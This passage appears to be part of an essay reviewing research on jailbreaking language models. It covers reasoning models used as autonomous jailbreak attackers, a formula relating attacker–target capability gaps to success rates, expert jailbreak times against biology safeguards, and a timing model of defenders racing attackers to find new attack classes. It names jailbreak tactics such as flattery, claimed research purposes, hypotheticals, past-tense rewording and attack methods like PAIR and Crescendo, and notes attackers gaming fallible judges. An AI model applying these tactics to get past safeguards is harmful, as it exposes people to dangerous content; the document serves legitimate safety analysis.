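Language models can now do the work of someone like Trim. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models written instructions and a harmful request, then left them alone. The attackers could plan in written reasoning hidden from the targets. They held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, covering 70 requests about subjects such as cybercrime, poisons and weapons. Three language models, two of which were also targets, rated each answer for harm from 0 to 5. Only a 5, meaning instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

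| Model | Role | Requests with a top-rated answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 90% |
| GPT-4o | Target | 61% |
| o4-mini | Target | 34% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 3% |

The study's overall success rate of 97% is pooled, so a request counts as broken if any of the four attackers got a top-rated answer from any of the nine targets. The figures in the table seem to be pooled in the same way. A single conversation was much less likely to succeed. But the attackers clearly made a difference, because when the researchers sent the requests directly, no target gave top-rated answers to more than about 4% of them. Qwen3 did badly as an attacker mainly because it kept telling the target its plans, and sometimes began trying to prevent the jailbreak.

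The attacking models used flattery or friendliness in 85% of cases, a claimed educational or research purpose in 69%, and a hypothetical situation in 66%. Hagendorff and colleagues had suggested most of these tactics in their instructions, and saw "little additional creativity". Their experiment suggests that someone with no skill at jailbreaking can get a model to do it, but it gives little reason to expect new classes of attack from models like these.

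### The capability gap between attacker and target

More capable models make better attackers, but they are also harder to attack. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in more than 600 attacker-target pairings. They removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models and had them attack 29 targets with four published methods, including PAIR, TAP and Crescendo. For each pairing, they used the result from the method that got the target to comply with the largest share of 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

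If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, both as fractions, the gap between them is

d = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

This is zero when the two are equal and negative when the target is more capable. The success rate s then roughly follows

ln(s / (1 − s)) = 1.73 × d − 0.79

The two numbers come from the median of the curves for individual targets, excluding a few early Llama models that fitted badly. For equally capable models, d is 0 and the formula gives a success rate of 31%. Each increase of 1 in d multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6.

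Panfilov and colleagues used the formula to predict how well a human attacker would do against better models, assuming the person would score 89.8% on the exam. The table shows the predictions for five possible targets.

| Target's exam score | Gap d | Predicted success for the human attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.33 | 82% |
| 80% | 0.79 | 64% |
| 90% | −0.02 | 30% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 98% | −1.72 | 2% |

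If this is right, people will soon be poor attackers, because their capability stays about the same while models improve. Each new open-weight model would also put older products at greater risk. A target would gain little protection from being slightly more capable than its attacker. An open-weight attacker that scored 88% would succeed 24% of the time against a target that scored 90%, compared with 31% if their scores were equal.

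The forecast for people is much less certain than the formula makes it look. The researchers tested no human attackers, and their best attacker model scored only about 62%. People devised all four methods, and the experiment measured how well models carried them out. A person who thinks of a new method can change the curve itself. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this and note that people discovered several strategies, such as putting a request in the past tense, that automated attackers don't come up with unprompted. Even so, they cite *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025) as evidence that the best models already match experienced red teamers. In that study, people got models past their own refusals so that the models would attack others.

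An attacking model's success correlated most closely with its scores in social-science subjects such as psychology, and less closely with those in science and engineering. The difference was modest, because good models do well in nearly everything, but it fits the success of Valen Tagliabue, the prizewinner with a background in psychology.

Other evidence casts doubt on whether capable models are naturally harder to break. Using data from Gray Swan's 2025 contest on AI agents, AISI found that scores on a science exam explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted human attacks (R² = 0.097). It concluded that the effort a company puts into its defences matters far more. The two results may be compatible. Panfilov and colleagues included targets as small as Llama 3.2 1B, whereas the contest compared models closer in ability, where differences in safety training would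 stand out more. The early Llama models, which were exceptions in Panfilov and colleagues' results, also resisted attacks better than their exam scores predicted.

An attacker's general capability also does not determine its skill at jailbreaking. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the attacker and adjusted its parameters during each attack according to what was working. With 120 attempts per request, this raised its average success rate across four targets from 56% to 72%. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger and newer model, the rate rose from 47% to 64%. The attacker started afresh for each request, so it built up no lasting knowledge, and the researchers measured whether attacks succeeded, not whether they were new. Still, the result weakens the assumption that attackers need a model nearly as good as the target.

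### How long experts need

Human experts were still breaking the best-defended models in 2025, though it was taking them longer. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It measured how long an expert needed to get reliable answers to forbidden biology questions from two leading models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak. AISI doesn't say whether that jailbreak belonged to a new class of attack.

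Jailbreak times depended heavily on the subject and the type of model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, gave five hours for biology and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Companies had put most of their effort into biology, so the longer times show what a determined defence can achieve but are little evidence of how well a model's other safeguards work.

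A model that takes seven hours to break is a serious obstacle for an amateur, but a professional can break it in a working day. As long as skilled people can break models that quickly, attackers don't need to wait for automated invention. But the institute's figures cover models released up to October 2025, and FAR.AI's results suggest that the best defences have improved since then.

### Whether models can have original ideas

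Recent mathematics is strong evidence that language models can originate ideas, even though the agents in *Claudini* and AutoRISE mostly recombined known methods. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that a computer can check. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

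This ability seems likely to carry over to attacks. In both cases a model searches a huge space for something that meets a stated condition, and it can try many ideas without a person watching. Finding an attack may be easier in one respect, since the attacker needs only an input that works, not a proof about it.

But a proof checker gives a definite answer, while a judge deciding whether a jailbreak worked makes mistakes that an attacker can learn to exploit. Mathematicians have also spent centuries developing concepts that a model can build on. No comparable theory explains why safety training fails, and the facts change with every new model. The proof is also only one success, and outsiders don't know how many other problems the same system failed to solve.

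The most important difference between mathematics and attacking models may be what each task rewards. A famous conjecture stays open because the known methods have failed, so anyone who proves it probably needs a new idea. An attacking agent can usually get a high score with role-play or an encoding, so it has no reason to look for a new method. To make attacks more like mathematics, a developer could repair a model against every known class of attack and then reward an agent only for breaking the repaired version. GPT-Red's training came close to this, because its targets kept learning to resist.

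Developers are better placed than attackers to run such a search, because they can keep repairing the target and searching again. They also have the models most likely to succeed. A leading developer therefore seems likely to have a program that regularly finds new classes of attack before any criminal has one. As defences improve, though, the old methods will also stop working for attackers' programs, which may push those programs towards new ones.

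### A race in months

The value of a developer's head start depends on how quickly it can use it. Suppose that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by L months, and that a developer needs F months to find a class of attack with its new model and R months to repair it. If attackers find the same class as soon as they have an equally good open-weight model, the time left over is

M = L − F − R

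If the lag is six months and the defender takes one month to find the class and two to repair it, M is 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 months, so the defender finishes with three months to spare.

Open-weight models may be less than six months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate, based on when a closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a broad index of abilities. By that measure, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

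Open-weight models' lag seems longer for hacking, which may be a better guide to skill at attacking models. AISI estimated it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is similar (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*; summarized in Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

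| Estimate of the lag | Lag | Time left after one month to find and two to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Simple example | 6 months | 3 months |
| Raschka, all abilities, 3 December 2026 | 3 months | None |
| Epoch AI, all abilities, average since January 2026 | 4 months | 1 month |
| AISI, hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months | 1–4 months |
| Barry, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | 3–4 months |

Even Raschka's 93 days may overstate the time available, because the count kept rising after Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Its weights became public on 4 November, only 64 days after a closed model first reached the same level. A developer that started work when the closed model reached that level and needed three months would have finished about a month after the weights were public.

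However, all these figures start from the day a closed model became public. A company that uses the model privately for two months beforehand can add two months to its lead. That private period matters most if attackers can use the closed model itself, as Trim did with Claude, because they then don't have to wait for an open-weight version. In that case the developer needs to finish finding and repairing the class, which takes three months in this example, before release.

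Attackers will probably also need time to search. If they took a month, the defender would gain a month. But many attackers can search at once, so the defender gains only as much time as the fastest one needs.

The formula also assumes that every search takes exactly as long as expected. Suppose instead that the time to find a class varies at random around an average of one month, so that the chance of finding it within T months is

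1 − e^(−T)

A lead over attackers that is long enough to find one class of attack may be far too short to find many. In an invented example, a developer with a six-month lead needs two months for repairs, which leaves four months to search and a 98% chance of finding a given class in time. With a three-month lead, it has one month to search and a 63% chance. If there are ten such classes and the searches are independent, the chance of finding all ten in time is 83% with the longer lead and 1% with the shorter one.

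A published fix can show attackers the flaw it repairs. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes how the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. An AI company that announces a new class of attack as soon as its own model is safe could expose other companies' models in the same way.

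All of this assumes that a repair exists. If it doesn't, R has no limit and even a long lead doesn't help. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and Willison quotes a news report's remark that perfect resistance to jailbreaks "may be impossible". A lead also doesn't help with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, even if its developer knows how to fix the weakness. For a closed model, the company can still limit what the model can do or who may use it, but neither measure depends on finding the attack first.
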